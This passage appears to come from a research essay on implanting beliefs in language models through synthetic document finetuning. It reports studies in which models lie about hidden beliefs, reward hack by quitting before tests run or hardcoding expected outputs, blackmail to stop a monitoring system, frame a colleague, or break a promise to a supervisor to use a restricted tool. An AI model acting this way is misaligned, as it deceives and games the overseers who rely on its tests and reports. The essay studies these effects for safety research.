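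Researchers would then have to check the probe separately in each condition, because a probe that works on prompted models may tell us very little about trained ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to act on a hidden belief, for instance that the user is a woman, and to deny it when asked. Three detectors that read activations or output probabilities had median accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained ones, where 0.50 is chance. Cooney and colleagues point out that checking a probe is also somewhat circular, because researchers need to know what a model believes before they can tell whether the probe is right. To determine this, Cooney's team relied on the models' written reasoning, which limits the method to beliefs that appear there.

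The choice of probe can decide the comparison in advance. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. By that definition, a prompt can never make "English" the default belief about Darrieux, because the ordinary assistant still answers "French". SDF makes it the default belief as soon as the model reliably says "English" unprompted, even if the training has only taught the assistant to play a new role. A probe that follows the current speaker has the opposite bias and will register the false fact as a belief after almost any convincing prompt.

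Researchers could avoid some of these problems by testing whether the model uses the representation. If they pushed the representation of "Darrieux's mother tongue is English" towards "false", a model that relied on it should also stop calling her mother tongue Germanic and start scheduling English lessons. Doing the same to the pretending model would show whether playing along also depends on that representation.

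## Does the false belief change behaviour far from the fact?

A person who believes that bluffing is part of poker can bluff all evening without concluding that they are a liar. The belief affects what they learn from their own behaviour, even if nobody asks about it. If a false belief works like genuine knowledge in a language model, it should also affect what the model does and what it learns from later training in situations the training documents never described.

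Changing behaviour far from the false fact is harder than the downstream tasks on which SDF does well, such as writing code for a smart oven, because those tasks still involve the fact. The most direct test is *Shallow Beliefs*, in which Jose and Stastny used documents to teach a model that cheating on a task's scoring is acceptable, then trained it to cheat. Their experiment builds on two earlier findings.

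### How a narrow lesson spreads

The first finding is emergent misalignment, which Sturgeon and colleagues produced by training a model to give bad medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original case, in which finetuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code led a model to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other subjects. Most of this misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

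One explanation is that a model treats its training examples as evidence about who wrote them. Slipping insecure code to an unsuspecting user suggests a malicious author, and the model becomes more like that author everywhere. Nadaf's own experiment gives this some support. In an unmodified 14-billion-parameter model, Nadaf found directions in the activations that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking them during harmful finetuning cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. The finetuning therefore seems to use an association that the model already has. (Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the result isn't as clean as it sounds.)

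The second finding comes from inoculation prompting, which means asking for the unwanted behaviour in the prompt during training and removing the request afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts similarly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets.

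Their explanation is that the request makes the behaviour unsurprising, so training changes the model's general habits less. This resembles contextual shadowing, where leaving a news item in the prompt keeps a model from learning it.

### The same idea, taught by documents

Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could provide this protection in advance. They generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, describing a world in which developers welcome reward hacking because it exposes weaknesses in their tests. They mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary text and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the mixture.

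They then trained models with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The system prompt described how to cheat by quitting the program before any test ran or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Models that learned to cheat eventually did so almost every time.

The misalignment score averages ten measures. Eight come from conversations staged by an automated auditor. The other two come from scenarios in which the model can use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, or can frame a colleague for a legal violation.

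| Starting model | Framing in the prompt while learning to cheat | Misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | None | 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs |
| Ordinary Llama | Cheating is acceptable here | About the same as models that never learned to cheat |
| Llama trained on the documents | None | 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs |

So the prompt protected this model and the documents did not. The document-trained model even came out worse than the ordinary one on all ten measures. (Inoculation prompting doesn't always work. Jose and Stastny note that another group, Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.)

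Some of the extra misalignment was there before the model learned to cheat. In the blackmail scenario, training on the documents raised the rate of misbehaviour from about zero to about 90%, for reasons the researchers don't fully understand. Excluding that scenario, learning to cheat raised the document-trained model's misalignment score from 0.298 to 0.432, and the ordinary model's only from 0.265 to 0.298. When the researchers fixed the tests so that cheating was impossible, the document-trained model's score rose only to 0.334, so most of its increase depended on learning to cheat.

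The behavioural tests of belief did not predict this. They suggested that the documents had worked better than the prompt, because the document-trained model rated its own cheating more favourably than the ordinary model did, even when the ordinary model was given one of the inoculation prompts.

### Why the prompt reached further

In this case, a few sentences in a prompt had more influence on behaviour in unrelated situations than training on 200 million tokens of documents. A prompt normally has no effect once it is removed, but this one was in the context at every training step, so it influenced how training changed the weights. A model that cheats after reading that cheating is wanted is only following instructions, so its behaviour is poor evidence of a malicious character. The document-trained model had to recall that justification while it was cheating, and apparently it didn't.

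This doesn't show that the model believed the prompt. One version was an instruction to "reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", and the other gave passing the grading script as the model's only goal. A model can follow either instruction without forming a view about whether reward hacking is acceptable in general.

### Was the belief at fault?

The claim that cheating is acceptable also differs from a plain fact like a baking temperature. A model can accept that developers approve of reward hacking and still associate it with bad characters.

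The documents' message was also narrower than the prompt's. One published example, an invented magazine article from 2035, praises AI systems that find loopholes and tell their developers about them. The later training rewarded cheating whether or not the model reported it. A model that fully believed the article could reasonably have concluded that its own unreported cheating was bad. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better. The mismatch between the documents and the later training seems as important methodologically as the amount of training.

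Another possibility is that the later training overwrote the belief, which does happen. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well or badly. The documents about bad behaviour made the model's answers worse on questions close to their content, but this effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. Neither kind of document had a consistent effect in realistic tasks.

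Overwriting is a less convincing explanation for the result in *Shallow Beliefs*, because the later training lasted only 24 small steps and a different implanted association survived it. That association came from 19,000 documents claiming that AIs that reward hack also tend to judge actions by their consequences. After the model trained on these documents learned to cheat, it gave many more consequentialist reasons when answering ethical questions. Neither the documents alone nor the cheating alone had much effect.

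Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association but does not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and general misbehaviour, though they call this distinction a simplification. Their conclusion fits the finding that SDF implants plausible facts more deeply than absurd ones. But the two experiments also differ in that one set of documents had to make a trait appear and the other had to prevent one.

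### Knowing a fact and thinking of it

The document-trained model may also have failed to recall the belief when it was relevant. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes this as a saliency problem, in which a model states the implanted fact when asked but doesn't use it during a task. For example, a model that has learned that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not apply that preference when it rewrites a program in TypeScript. Training documents about rewriting TypeScript programs to satisfy European rules would link the fact more closely to that task.

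They had more success after dropping the document tags and the ordinary web text, which normally keep models from mentioning the fact where it is irrelevant. Jose and Stastny kept both, which may have made the belief harder to recall during the coding problems. However, the system prompt for those problems used the words "reward hacks", which is a very clear reminder.

An experiment that combined documents with a prompt provides better evidence for this explanation. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents saying that the token marks a mode in which AIs misbehave for research purposes. Then they trained it to give dangerous advice, with the token in the system prompt. When they tested it without the token, its broad misalignment rate was 0.17,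 compared with 0.41 for a model that was given similar prompts but not the documents.

Knowledge from documents can therefore protect a model if the prompt invokes it. But ordinary inoculation prompting limited broad misalignment about as well, and the method didn't work consistently on a smaller model. The documents' content also mattered less than one might expect, since the rate still fell to 0.22 when they said only that the special mode makes AIs talk about baking.

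### A belief that changed what a model did

Other experiments show that SDF beliefs can have large effects on behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model on opposite claims about its grader, the automated process that scores its work during training. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps these two preferences. The researchers aimed to describe only what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, so that the model couldn't simply copy the behaviour of AIs in the documents.

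The test was a coding task in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its reinforcement learning broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a version from earlier in the same training, the figures were 40% and 24%.

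A belief about the grader changes behaviour only if the model cares what the grader thinks, and the later version apparently cared more than the earlier one. So a model may believe an implanted fact deeply and still not act on it, because the fact has no bearing on its goals.

Højmark and colleagues chose training over prompting because a model might disbelieve such claims in a prompt or recognise them as a test. In *Shallow Beliefs*, by contrast, the researchers only needed the model to follow the prompt.

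### What the training damages

SDF also has unintended effects. Højmark and Scheurer found that 2% to 10% of outputs from one model, gpt-oss-120b, ended in gibberish, probably because training on plain documents had weakened its tendency to end a reply. Their generated documents were also less varied than they looked, and the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times. Replying to another researcher's question, they reported that some of their models had also become worse at following instructions and answering knowledge questions.

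In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) studied a side effect they call reality drift. They trained models on documents about hidden behaviours, such as a concern for animal welfare, and then asked them whether unrelated people, companies and products were real. Qwen3-14B's estimate of the chance that the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% before training to 53% afterwards. Its estimate for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%.

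They suspect that the damage comes from training a finished chat model on raw documents, which interferes with what it learned in its later training as an assistant. Their remedy, grafting, trains the base model (the version from before that later training) and adds the resulting weight change to the chat model:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \Delta_{\text{SDF}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{SDF}}$ is the change that the documents produce in the base model's weights. The chat model itself never trains on the documents.

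The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the probability a model gives that real things exist and the probability it gives that made-up things exist. It also gives a score for how decisively the model prefers one item to another. The score falls as the model's preferences become closer to random.

| Measure | Original chat model | Ordinary SDF | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real against made-up, Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
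| Real against made-up, Llama 3.3 70B | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Decisiveness, Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Decisiveness, Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |

Starting each document with a masked tag also removed much of the drift, but it made the models show the intended behaviour less. (Sutradhar and Roger's prompt-conditioned model, which relies on a tag too, had smaller side effects than ordinary SDF.)

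Grafting has a similar drawback on Llama. The grafted model scored 97.8% for belief that the invented things in its documents were real, compared with 94.8% for the ordinary SDF model. Yet it scored only 42.5 out of 100 for showing the behaviour that the documents described, compared with 74.6 for ordinary SDF and 27.2 for the original model. Training can evidently instil the belief without instilling the behaviour as strongly.

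### Depth or imprecision?

A spreading effect is evidence of a deep belief only if it follows from the implanted fact. Nothing about animal welfare implies that the Tyrell Corporation exists, so reality drift of this kind doesn't show that the belief is well connected.

Højmark and colleagues saw a case that does pass this test. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law prefers a certain style of code. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse European law, and adopted the style. A real belief supports this sort of inference, but it spoiled the measurement because the researchers had wanted to change only one belief. They add that part of the effect may have had a cruder cause, with one newly learned preference affecting another.

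Comparison with other training methods suggests that reality drift comes from imprecise training. Nutter and colleagues trained a model on the documents before teaching it to be an assistant. It believed in the documents' invented things as firmly as an ordinary SDF model did, but its belief in unrelated made-up things was only 5 percentage points higher than in a control model without the documents. If drift were part of believing the documents, it should have appeared in this model too.

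Their experiment with five plain false facts supports this. Partway through ordinary SDF, Qwen3-14B scored 84 out of 100 for belief in the facts, and the gap between real and made-up things was 60 points. During the rest of training, belief rose to 93 and the gap recovered slightly to 67, so the model believed the false facts more while confusing real and made-up things less.

The same damage makes the results of *Shallow Beliefs* harder to interpret, because Jose and Stastny also trained a finished chat model on documents. Some of the extra misalignment could have come from the document training making the model's preferences less stable, regardless of what the model believed about cheating. Training another copy on the same number of documents about an unrelated subject, and then teaching it to cheat, would show how much of the misalignment came from this instability.
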